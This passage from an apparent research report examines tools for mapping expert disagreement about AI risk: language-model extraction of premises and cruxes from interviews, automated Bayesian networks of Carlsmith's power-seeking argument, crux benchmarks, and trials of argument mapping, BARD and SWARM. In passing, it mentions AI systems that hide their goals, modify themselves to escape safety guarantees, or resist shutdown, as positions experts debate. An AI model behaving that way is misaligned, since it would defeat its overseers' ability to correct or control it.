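| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 4.9% |
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block other systems' attempts to manipulate its user | 32.3% |
| Evaluative | Interaction with real people is preferable | 42.5% |
| Definitional | A claim that nobody can test is speculation, not science | 39.7% |

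People nearly always state their forecasts, but they often leave out values and definitions, perhaps because they assume everyone shares them. 76.0% of the conclusions rest on at least one implicit premise.

An implicit premise can be the most disputed part of an argument. The investor Marc Andreessen said on the podcast that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and used this against warnings about AI. The models supplied the missing premise, that it is extraordinary to claim AI will destroy humanity. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration disagreed about this premise. It should have its own box on a map, where someone can object to it. However, the models labelled it factual, and a group that trusted the label might look for data when the dispute is about what to expect by default.

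The 76.0% figure measures how often the models found something missing from a speaker's argument. They start from the assumption that the argument holds together and add whatever premise would make it do so, though the speaker may never have believed that premise.

### Where optimists and pessimists divide

Koçak, Puranam and Truong compared guests' views on three topics: existential risk, jobs and human relationships. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same person. For each pair, the models judged whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for the premises that conflicted.

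The conclusions conflicted in 82.0% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk, but in only 36.9% of the pairs on jobs and 25.7% of those on relationships. Many people who seem to disagree about AI companions are therefore making compatible claims. For example, one guest might say that a companion comforts lonely people and another might say that its maker could use it to manipulate them, and both could be right.

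The models also separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear once the root was settled. The table shows the percentage of roots of each kind, with that kind's share of all the premises in the two chains in brackets. If guests disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, the two numbers would match.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
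| Causal | 40.1 (28.6) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
| Forecast | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
| Factual | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Evaluative | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | 33.4 (25.6) |

(The evaluative figure for relationships covers all disagreements, including those that were not roots.)

On existential risk, guests mostly disagree about what will happen and what causes what. The months-long adversarial collaboration found the same. On jobs, nearly half the roots are forecasts, and much of the debate is about whether AI will create new work as earlier technologies did. Values seem to matter more in the debate about relationships, but that difference could be due to chance because there are only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

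Causal premises and forecasts can be hard to tell apart. For example, the claim that an AI assistant will block manipulation counts as causal here, but it is also a prediction. So on existential risk, the combined share of about 66% is more reliable than the separate share for either category.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The study's main example compares the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concludes that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven disagreements and labelled three of them roots:

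- **A forecast.** LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and interact with malevolent people.
- **A causal claim.** LeCun thinks people can use good AI systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure leaves no second chance.
- **A factual claim.** LeCun says countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. The models again set this against Yampolskiy's premise about second chances.

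The models treated the other four as consequences of the forecast. LeCun wants to add guardrails step by step, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require software with no bugs for a century or more. LeCun would build in rules such as "obey humans", but Yampolskiy answers that no verification method can give certainty. LeCun expects better systems to be safer, while Yampolskiy thinks a system that rewrites itself could escape any guarantee. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades, and Yampolskiy compares safe AI to a perpetual motion machine.

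This is a useful summary of two very long interviews, but someone who knew the debate would want to correct it. The two forecasts don't conflict, since AI could improve gradually and still end up modifying itself. Agreeing on the forecast also wouldn't settle the other four disputes. For example, even if superintelligence took 50 years to arrive, verification could still leave some uncertainty. The two remaining roots look like one, since both depend on whether people could recover from the worst failures.

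The conclusions may not even conflict. No one can guarantee that planes will never crash, yet most people consider the risk of flying manageable. To contradict LeCun, Yampolskiy needs another premise that the models didn't supply, such as "without a permanent guarantee, a catastrophic failure is likely sooner or later". A mapper who corrected the draft would probably put recoverability at the centre and ask both men about it.

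### How people checked the extraction

To test the extraction step, two doctoral students extracted conclusions and chains by hand from 30 randomly chosen summaries, then judged what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In the models' November 2025 output, one or both students had reservations about 11 of the 109 chains, and they had found arguments that the models missed. In the June 2026 output, they accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing that the models had made up.

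That is a good result for a narrow test. The students worked from model-written summaries, so they couldn't notice if a summary misrepresented a guest. They also judged finished chains, and it is easier to accept a plausible reconstruction than to arrive at the same one independently. The same 30 summaries produced 109 chains in one version of the software and 200 in the next, so the number of arguments in the corpus depends heavily on the software, and another team should not expect to reproduce the count of 1,943.

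Mistaking a separate conclusion for a premise matters more on an argument map than in a list. One student read the AI researcher Andrew Ng as concluding that AI would increase inequality and concentrate power. The models instead treated this claim as a premise for a different conclusion, that debates about aligning artificial general intelligence are a distraction. The student commented that the models' reading was reasonable. But on a map, anyone who refuted the claim about inequality would seem to have weakened Ng's case that these debates are a distraction.

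The students did not check the later step, in which models look for disagreements. For that step, *Why They Disagree* reports how often the models agreed with one another. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found 74.2% of the conflicts and traced 59.9% to the same premises. Two models can agree on a mistake, so these rates cannot replace a check by someone who knows the subject.

### Merging duplicates

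Models can also group arguments that guests put in different words. For existential risk, they sorted the causal arguments into 38 optimistic mechanisms and 32 pessimistic ones. One pessimistic group contains 14 chains from 12 guests, who all argued roughly that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Ten guests made the optimistic argument that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. The researchers then matched the two sides' arguments by hand, because similar wording is not enough to show which argument is a response to which.

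A mapper needs a rule for when two boxes are duplicates. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) counts two questions as the same when the same evidence would settle both. That rule would keep "systems will resist shutdown" and "systems will act to keep themselves running" in separate boxes.

Reber and colleagues used a small model to score how well two texts match. They estimate that this took 86 times less computing power than asking a larger model to judge each pair. Any workshop would have enough computing power to compare hundreds of boxes this way. However, they checked the scores against another language model's judgements rather than people's, so a mapper should review any merger that would remove a disputed box.

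### Can a model name the cruxes in advance?

An organiser might ask a model for the cruxes before the experts arrive. Reber and colleagues tested a similar approach, using a model's own forecasts. They define a crux as a question on which a model's forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer might have changed the forecast.

Their larger experiment used 59 games in an American college basketball tournament. A model forecast each game nine times, working from prepared scouting reports. For each of a game's 36 pairs of forecasts, a model listed the factual questions on which the two forecasts disagreed. Separately, the forecasting model received all the scouting reports and predicted what those questions would be.

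To compare the two lists, the researchers pooled up to 25 questions from each and grouped those with the same meaning. The overlap is the share of groups containing questions from both lists. This number is hard to interpret on its own, because a question that matches no other forms a group of one and can never count as shared. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels "predicted" and "found" at random among the same questions and measured the overlap again. With 25 questions from each list, a group of two has a 51% chance of getting both labels, and a group of three has a 77% chance. The average of these chances over all the groups is the baseline, roughly the overlap one would expect if both lists came from the same source.

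They repeated the test with 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, on subjects such as economics and geopolitics. They also tried extracting cruxes from a single forecast.

| Source of the cruxes | Overlap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball, taken from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, predicted in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
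| Metaculus, taken from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes fell well below the baseline both times, so they were mostly different from the ones that later divided the models' forecasts. Before Iowa State played Kentucky, for example, the model predicted that the forecasts would differ over whether free throws would decide the game, but they differed over points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking for more specific cruxes reduced the gap by about a third. Reading one forecast came much closer, but on the basketball games it still missed many of the cruxes that the full set revealed.

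Some of the missed cruxes may not matter much. The number of turnovers is on record, and two forecasts might differ about it only because they were based on different scouting reports or a misreading of one. The overlap counts every question equally, even those that would barely have moved the forecast. On Metaculus, the model making the predictions was given only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches.

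The experiment also provides little direct evidence about people. Repeated forecasts by one model differ because of chance and the material the model receives each time, whereas LeCun and Yampolskiy have different theories, which they have defended in public for years. A model that fails to predict its own variation could still describe a well-documented human dispute accurately, but the experiment does not show whether it would.

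CruxBench, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues (2026), scores models against an outside standard, prediction market prices. A model names a crux for a market's question, and its score depends on how far the price moves once the crux is resolved. Reber and colleagues report that the strongest model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picks the resolution time at random. Both scores are very small, since learning the answer to a fifty-fifty question is worth one bit. Prices do reflect what people believe, but they might barely move after a theoretical result that changed an alignment researcher's mind.

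For now, an organiser should treat a model's list of cruxes as suggestions and get the real list from the experts' conditional ratings. Comparing many runs may be more useful for finding weak spots in a draft map. If a model maps the same paper ten times and a premise appears in only four maps, a person should look at that part of the paper first.

### From a text to a Bayesian network

A machine-drawn map becomes riskier once it contains numbers. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a 2025 master's thesis by Valentin Meyer, tries to automate what the MTAIR team did by hand. A language model first writes a paper's claims as an outline in ArgDown, a plain-text format for arguments. A program turns the outline into questions about probabilities, such as how likely developers are to deploy a system if the incentives are strong and the system hides its goals.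 The language model takes the answers from the paper, or estimates them where the paper gives none. The program then builds a Bayesian network that users can explore on screen.

For Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, this took more than 100 questions about probabilities, although Carlsmith had rated only six premises. The thesis prints part of the result, and the probabilities are inconsistent. The network gives human disempowerment a 20.8% chance, and catastrophe a 95% chance if disempowerment happens and zero otherwise. Catastrophe should therefore be about 20% likely, but the network has it at 5%.

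Carlsmith's first three ratings, 65%, 80% and 40%, multiply to exactly 20.8%. This probability that the argument holds through premise 3 seems to have been assigned to premise 5 by mistake. Software could have flagged the inconsistency, but only someone who knew the report could tell which number was wrong.

Numbers that the model estimated are harder to catch, because nothing contradicts them. Meyer's thesis gives a 70% chance that developers deploy a misaligned system and describes this as part of Carlsmith's original model, but none of Carlsmith's six ratings is for that event. The thesis also estimates that mandatory safety certification could reduce the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1.2%. A policymaker reading the network could easily think that Carlsmith had endorsed the 70% figure.

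The tests in the thesis are small. Two people independently mapped a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how current AI might add to existential risk. They agreed almost perfectly on the main causes and effects, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. This shows that people can agree on the structure of an argument while reading very different numbers into words like "may". Each person needed four to six hours, while the software took less than two minutes. The thesis reports no score for how well the software's output matched theirs, so the test doesn't show how accurate the software is. The thesis also presents several expectations as results, and it only proposes deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

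The sensible division of labour is for a model to draft the structure and the experts to supply the probabilities. An author can give a credence in a few seconds, and it will be their own.

### Letting experts correct the draft

No one appears to have published a test of a tool that lets experts correct a machine-drawn map while they talk. Meyer's design comes closest, with a pause for human review after the model drafts the structure and before it adds probabilities. In a live session, a model could also suggest wording for each new box, subject to the speaker's approval. This might reduce the delay that people dislike in dialogue mapping.

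Approval matters most for implicit premises. Suppose a researcher says a company shouldn't release a model because nobody can verify its goals. A language model might add the premise "companies should release only systems whose goals someone has verified". The researcher may reject it because it would rule out every chatbot now on sale, and explain that the argument was only about systems that act without supervision. This correction takes a minute in a workshop, but in a study of recordings the wrong premise stays, and the software may report that the researcher disagrees with someone they never opposed.

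Automation reaches people whom no organiser could bring together. *Why They Disagree* compares Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who appeared more than 300 episodes apart. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether everyone will share the gains and whether governments need to act, which the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" hide. However, such a comparison can set an opinion from 2018 against one from 2026, and either speaker may have changed their mind.

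As with Horn's maps, each speaker would need little time to check their own part. About 1,480 conclusions rest on an implicit premise, or roughly four per guest appearance. Many guests would ignore a request to check them, so the published map should mark each premise as stated, supplied by a model, or confirmed by the speaker. Readers who want an overview of the debate can use all three kinds, but anyone quoting a named person's view should leave out premises that only a model has supplied.

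## Measured effects on reasoning, group judgement and shared understanding

People who say that argument mapping works may mean that students reason better after a course in it, that groups reach better answers, or that group members understand one another better, agree more or enjoy the day. There is fair evidence that students reason better, and some evidence that structured software helps groups of analysts and volunteers. There is very little evidence on whether opponents understand each other better. None of the studies below had AI safety experts as participants.

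### What a study can measure

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reasoning | Each person takes a reasoning test before and after | People may only have got used to the test |
| Quality of the group's answer | Markers compare it with a known answer, or judge the reasoning without knowing who wrote it | A well-argued report can reach a false conclusion |
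| Accuracy about others' views | Each person predicts an opponent's ratings and reasons | Someone can guess the number and miss the reason |
| Convergence | The organiser compares the gap between private ratings before and after | People can agree on a mistake, or give in to a senior colleague |
| Satisfaction | Participants fill in a questionnaire | A pleasant day may change nothing |

Mutual understanding and agreement can change independently. Suppose Ana puts the chance that people lose control of an AI system at 40% and Ben puts it at 2%. Before the workshop, Ana guesses that Ben would say 15% and Ben guesses that Ana would say 90%, so their average error is 31.5 points. Afterwards their own estimates are unchanged, but Ana now guesses 3% for Ben and Ben guesses 45% for Ana, which reduces the average error to 3 points. They understand each other much better but have not converged. If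 both had instead moved to 20% because a famous colleague said so, the gap would have closed without either of them learning why the other had disagreed.

A group's answer can also improve through averaging alone, without anyone understanding the question better. If two people put the chance of an event at 10% and 50%, and it happens, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. The average forecast, 30%, has a squared error of 0.49. The squared error of the average forecast is never higher than the members' average squared error, even if the members have never met. A study that finds better group answers therefore needs to show that the discussion or the map improved them more than averaging alone would have.

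Questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect and the least reliable. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), a small study of students learning with AI tools, found changes only in self-reports, while measures of what the students could do stayed flat. The study could easily have missed a modest real gain, and many students started near the top of the scale. Still, the same pattern could occur at a workshop, and an organiser who collected only satisfaction scores would not detect it.

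Most of the studies below report an effect size called Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.7 means that the average person who had the training scores higher than 76% of those who didn't. Effect sizes also depend on who took part, because the same improvement gives a larger *d* in a group of people with similar scores. *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?* (Álvarez Ortiz, 2007) gives an example in which two studies both find a gain of 10 points. The effect size is 5 in the study with a standard deviation of 2, and 4 in the study with a standard deviation of 2.5.

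### Courses for students

In a series of trials at the University of Melbourne, van Gelder and colleagues had students on two courses practise argument mapping for a semester. The students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test before and after, and the better result counted for 5% of their mark to encourage effort on both. Their scores rose by about 20%, an effect size of 0.87. Twardy, who tried the method as an outsider, claims in *Argument maps improve critical thinking* (2004) that it produced more than three times the gains of other methods.

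Students improve a little during any semester, so Álvarez Ortiz pooled 119 results from 52 studies to see how mapping courses compared with others:

| Course | Results pooled | Gain in one semester |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects outside philosophy, with no teaching of critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 |
| Philosophy, with no separate teaching of critical thinking | 6 | 0.26 |
| Critical thinking in philosophy departments, without maps | 16 | 0.34 |
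| Critical thinking in philosophy departments, with maps | 10 | 0.68 |
| The seven of those ten with the most mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 |

In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, van Gelder (2015) later pooled 26 studies of mapping courses and found an average effect of about 0.7, with 0.85 for the 15 most intensive. If all 26 studies were the same size, the other 11 would average about 0.5. The same rough calculation with Álvarez Ortiz's figures gives about 0.45 for the three courses with less mapping. Both results are closer to the 0.34 for teaching without maps than to the results of the intensive courses, so most of the advantage seems to come with a lot of practice. However, the intensive courses also had instructors who were good at mapping, and nobody has separated the effect of the extra practice from that of the instructors.

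None of this evidence came from a randomised trial, and van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had run one for a mapping course. Students who sign up for a reasoning course may be keen to improve and might have improved anyway. Álvarez Ortiz raises this problem about philosophy students, and also found that one philosophy course did unusually well after its teachers switched to the Keller Plan, a teaching method that doesn't use maps. Another limitation is that van Gelder developed the mapping software and supervised Álvarez Ortiz's thesis.

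Other ways of teaching critical thinking may work just as well. *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions*, a 2008 meta-analysis of 117 studies of critical thinking instruction in general, found an average effect of 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.61. If the effects followed a bell curve, more than a quarter would be above 0.7.

In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) used a comparison group and a better test. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The 56 controls were other first-years, and the researchers tried to recruit those who had wanted a place in the seminar but missed out, which reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT,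 the American law school entrance test. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the controls by 0.5, giving a *d* of 0.71. But the seminar students had started with lower scores, and people who start low tend to improve more. Adjusting for this reduced the seminar students' estimated advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

The students spent three hours a week in class and about five and a half on homework, roughly 100 hours in all, and received individual comments every week. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show how much the diagrams contributed, because the controls had no comparable teaching in analysing arguments without them. They also give a reason to doubt the larger figures above. In studies where students took both tests, the gains on the LSAT were only a third of those on the California test.

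More recent evidence also leaves unclear what the diagrams add. In *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026), students who used a program's visual map more tended to write essays that handled hidden assumptions and opposing views better. However, more diligent students would probably both use the map more and write better essays.

### Large groups online

Argument maps are appealing for online discussions among hundreds of people because each point need appear only once. *A model to support collective reasoning* (2020) describes the Deliberatorium, a system developed by Mark Klein that lets a large group map arguments and the links between them, and then combines the members' opinions.

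Getting people to use such a map is difficult. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of mass online deliberation, describes a 2010 study in which users needed a lot of help from moderators to fit new ideas into the map and took their ordinary conversation elsewhere. This also makes measurement harder, because a researcher who counts posts on the map will miss the conversations in which people were persuading each other. Some later platforms have put ordinary comment threads next to the map.

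*Socratrees* (2018) reports a similar trade-off with a mapping tool for the general public. Its designers concluded that the structure made arguments more transparent and might help people find common ground, but made contributing harder. None of the people they asked knew any argumentation theory. The designers doubt that better software could entirely remove the difficulty, because working out which statement supports which is most of critical thinking.

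An expert workshop avoids some of the online platforms' problems because the mapper handles the notation and participants talk in the same room as the map. If the group later sends its map to several hundred people for comments, it should expect the same problems and let people reply in ordinary sentences.

### BARD: building a Bayesian network as a group

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, wanted analysts to write better-reasoned reports. Its CREATE programme paid four university teams to build software for reasoning in groups. One of these tools, BARD, lets a small group build a Bayesian network of what causes what. Among the systems tested under CREATE with available results, BARD is the closest to a facilitated causal-modelling session. Its designers included the psychologist Ulrike Hahn, who later worked on mapping scientific disputes.

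The group works through six steps:

1. Study the problem and list the possible explanations.
2. Choose the variables.
3. Draw the arrows between them.
4. Enter the probabilities.
5. Try the network on particular scenarios.
6. Write the report.

At each step, members first work alone and can't see anyone else's version until they publish their own. They then discuss the differences anonymously and may revise their work or go back a step. A facilitator keeps the process moving and combines the work into a group version, adding as little as possible. This is a form of Delphi study without fixed rounds. Working alone first protects members' initial thoughts from a dominant member's influence, but some of that influence may return once they can see one another's answers.

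The network helps because people are bad at certain kinds of probabilistic reasoning. One is "explaining away". Suppose there is a 30% chance that it rained last night and, independently, a 20% chance that the sprinkler ran, and either would make the lawn wet. The chance of a wet lawn is 44%, so if you see that the lawn is wet, the chance that the sprinkler ran rises to 0.20 ÷ 0.44, or about 45%. If you then learn that it rained, the chance that the sprinkler ran should fall back to 20%, because the rain already accounts for the wet grass. People tend not to adjust enough. They also struggle with evidence that isn't independent, such as a second medical test of the same type, which may repeat the first test's mistake.

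Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested the system on three problems of this sort, two of which had two parts. They randomly assigned 198 people to 25 BARD teams and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. The BARD users had about two hours of initial training. The people working alone learned pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly. Over five weeks both groups wrote reports, and markers gave points for correct answers and for particular pieces of reasoning.

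The last column below estimates what a team would score if it handed in the best of five reports written alone. These estimates are not from the trial.

| Problem | Points available | Average, working alone | Average, BARD teams | Best of five working alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
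| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Korb and colleagues report effect sizes of 1.4 to 2.2 for the three problems, using Glass' Δ, which is like Cohen's *d* but uses only the control group's standard deviation. IARPA had hoped for 0.25 at this stage and 1.0 by the end of the programme. The BARD teams clearly wrote better reports. Marking bias doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the marks did not change noticeably when the researchers disguised some reports as coming from the other group.

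But the trial compares teams with individuals, and teams have an advantage whatever software they use. About five people took part in each team in a typical week. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five people will on average score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 6.2 on the first problem (3.5 + 1.16 × 2.3). Picking the best solo report would therefore account for about 70% of the BARD teams' lead on that problem, 45% on the second part of the kernel problem, and nearly all of it on the second part of the cyberattack problem. These estimates are probably too high, because a real team wouldn't always recognise its best report. Still, a fair test seems to need groups who use ordinary shared documents. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that such groups would have beaten BARD, but they did not test any.

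A comparison with an earlier experiment is also awkward for the idea that teamwork explains the result. Cruz, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, had people use BARD's software alone, on a similar set of problems:

| Experiment | Using BARD | Not using BARD | Glass' Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with BARD against individuals | 48% of points | 32% of points | 0.8 |
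| Teams with BARD against individuals | 41% of points | 17% of points | 1.7 |

The effect doubled because the comparison group scored much lower in the second experiment. The BARD teams also scored lower than the individuals in the first. Korb and colleagues still read the doubling as some evidence that working in groups helps. They suggest, reasonably, that scores fell because the earlier participants came from a university's regular pool of volunteers, worked in a laboratory and could earn bonuses for good answers. That may be right, but the two experiments differed in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the group work contributed.

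The same researchers also tested whether people improve a diagram after seeing other people's, and found medium to very large gains. Participants thought the other diagrams came from members of their own group, but the researchers had collected them earlier from similar people and chosen which to show. The result is a good sign for bringing rival seed maps to a workshop, since people evidently can learn from a diagram that differs from their own. It is weaker evidence about how people respond to a diagram from a known opponent in the same room.

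### SWARM: less structure, more argument

Another CREATE team, led by van Gelder at the University of Melbourne, built SWARM. Van Gelder had promoted argument mapping for years, but SWARM does not make people draw maps. According to *Pursuit*, the university's magazine, its designers started from the observation that many people already enjoy arguing in online forums and writing documents together. Teams using SWARM see the problem on the left of the screen, a shared workspace for drafts in the middle and a chat on the right. *The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis* describes an optional "lens kit" of techniques, such as listing alternative hypotheses, for teams that want more structure.

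SWARM also had a different aim from BARD, whose Delphi method leads a group towards a reasoned consensus. SWARM was meant to produce a well-reasoned analysis of a problem. Van Gelder told GCN (2017) that its main objective was "not rational consensus" and that the approach "requires ongoing disagreement". The team also planned to have software profile each person's strengths and weaknesses in reasoning and use the profiles to assemble especially good teams.

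*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) tested the platform with professional analysts. It compared reports that groups of analysts wrote on the platform with reports that analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods and tools. The platform reports were better reasoned, with an effect size of 1.37, which would put the average platform report above 91% of the others. The study leaves open whether their conclusions were also more often correct. The platform combined group work, shared drafting and a new technique called "contending analyses", among other features, so the result supports using them together but doesn't show the effect of any one of them.

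BARD had larger effects than SWARM, but the trials used different people, problems and scoring, so the results don't show which system is better. IARPA planned to test all four CREATE systems against a common control group, but it stopped the experiment early, without any usable data, because so many of the unpaid or barely paid volunteers left.

Dropout rates suggest that the training needed for structured methods puts some people off. In IARPA's trial, the share of people who left during training was roughly proportional to how long the training took. In the BARD trial, which paid its participants, 29% of those assigned to BARD left before finishing the training, compared with 12% of those working alone, whose training was shorter. After training, BARD users were slightly less likely to drop out than those working alone, and by the end about half of each group had left. Those who finished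 the training seem to have found the system bearable, and perhaps liked having company.

Both teams could reasonably claim success, and their lessons about structure are compatible because they had different kinds of problem in mind. BARD's designers concluded that novices can learn to build a useful network in a couple of hours, at least for problems that suit it. Their test problems suited it extremely well because each had correct answers and the instructions supplied the probabilities. SWARM's designers wanted a tool for reports on questions whose variables nobody knows in advance. A dispute about AI risk begins as this kind of question, but a group might turn a small part of it into a problem that suits a network, for example by working out how much evidence a second safety test adds if it uses the same tasks as the first.

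### How much carries over to AI safety experts

Experts may have little to gain from the skills that mapping courses teach. Álvarez Ortiz describes interviews in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked people about problems such as crime and unemployment. Most struggled to give evidence for their opinions or think of counterarguments, while the philosophers in the sample did both perfectly. AI safety researchers who argue for a living might also do both perfectly before a mapping workshop, leaving no room for improvement. *Argumentative Reasoning* (Ricco, 2025) reviews evidence that skill in argument is associated with better academic results, but that evidence concerns children, adolescents and young adults.

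Van Gelder says that mapping the argument in even a short text can be surprisingly hard for philosophers. Perhaps people who are very good at producing arguments are less good at seeing exactly how someone else's argument is structured. If so, the most useful part of mapping for experts would be reconstructing an opponent's case.

The best evidence on shared understanding comes from the Princeton study. Cullen and colleagues had a grader score essays from 15 seminar students and 44 students on a large lecture course, without knowing who had written them. Both groups had done the same reading and answered the same questions. The seminar students showed a better understanding of the arguments, averaging 7.5 points to the lecture students' 5.8, and presented them more accurately. This is close to the shared understanding that workshop organisers want. But the sample was small, and the seminar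 students had practised mapping for months, while a workshop may last a single day. The students were also describing the arguments of writers who could not correct them, whereas experts at a workshop can object if they are misrepresented.

A bigger difference is that some AI researchers have taken public positions. A BARD user could change an arrow in an anonymous diagram about a cyberattack and lose nothing, but an AI researcher who has spent years telling journalists that the risk is 20%, or that it is nonsense, has to consider their reputation and perhaps their employer. None of these experiments gave people a public stake in one answer, so they can't show whether the methods would still work if people had one. SWARM's analysts are the closest match because they are professionals doing something like their real job, though intelligence analysts rarely have public positions. IARPA also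 reports that roughly 100 researchers from eight leading Australian universities used SWARM to collaborate remotely. That shows specialists are willing to use a loosely structured system, but nobody measured what they got out of it.

SWARM's approach to disagreement probably suits AI safety experts better than BARD's search for consensus. The opponents in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk barely changed their views, so a method that depends on their agreement is likely to produce no result. A report that sets out two well-argued positions would at least be useful to other people.

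The Princeton students got weekly comments on their maps, and BARD's participants saw a model answer after each of the first two problems. Nobody can give AI safety experts a model answer about catastrophe by 2100, but software can give them feedback on consistency by immediately showing when their ratings for six premises don't fit their rating for the conclusion. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which works out correctly what follows from the numbers you put in. This benefit should carry over well to experts, who make the same arithmetic errors as everyone else. But the network can't check whether the numbers are any good, and most of the dispute about AI risk is over the numbers. The BARD trial didn't test people's estimates at all.

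Based on these studies, experts who map a debate will probably notice inconsistencies in their own views and may get better at stating their opponents' views. The studies give much less reason to expect more accurate forecasts, and hardly any to expect the experts to agree.

A proper trial of group answers would be hard to run in so small a field. Korb and colleagues calculated that they would need 21 scores from each side of the comparison to detect an effect size of 0.8. If each group of eight produced one score, and half the groups used maps while the other half just talked, the trial would need 336 experts. Field's survey, which asked much less of people, got 111 responses. Testing how accurately people understand others' views would be easier, because each participant provides a score. About 34 people, each predicting an opponent's ratings before and after the workshop, would be enough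 to detect a medium-sized improvement if their scores were independent. The real number would be higher because people who spend a day together influence one another. Some participants would also have to spend the day talking without a map, as a comparison group.
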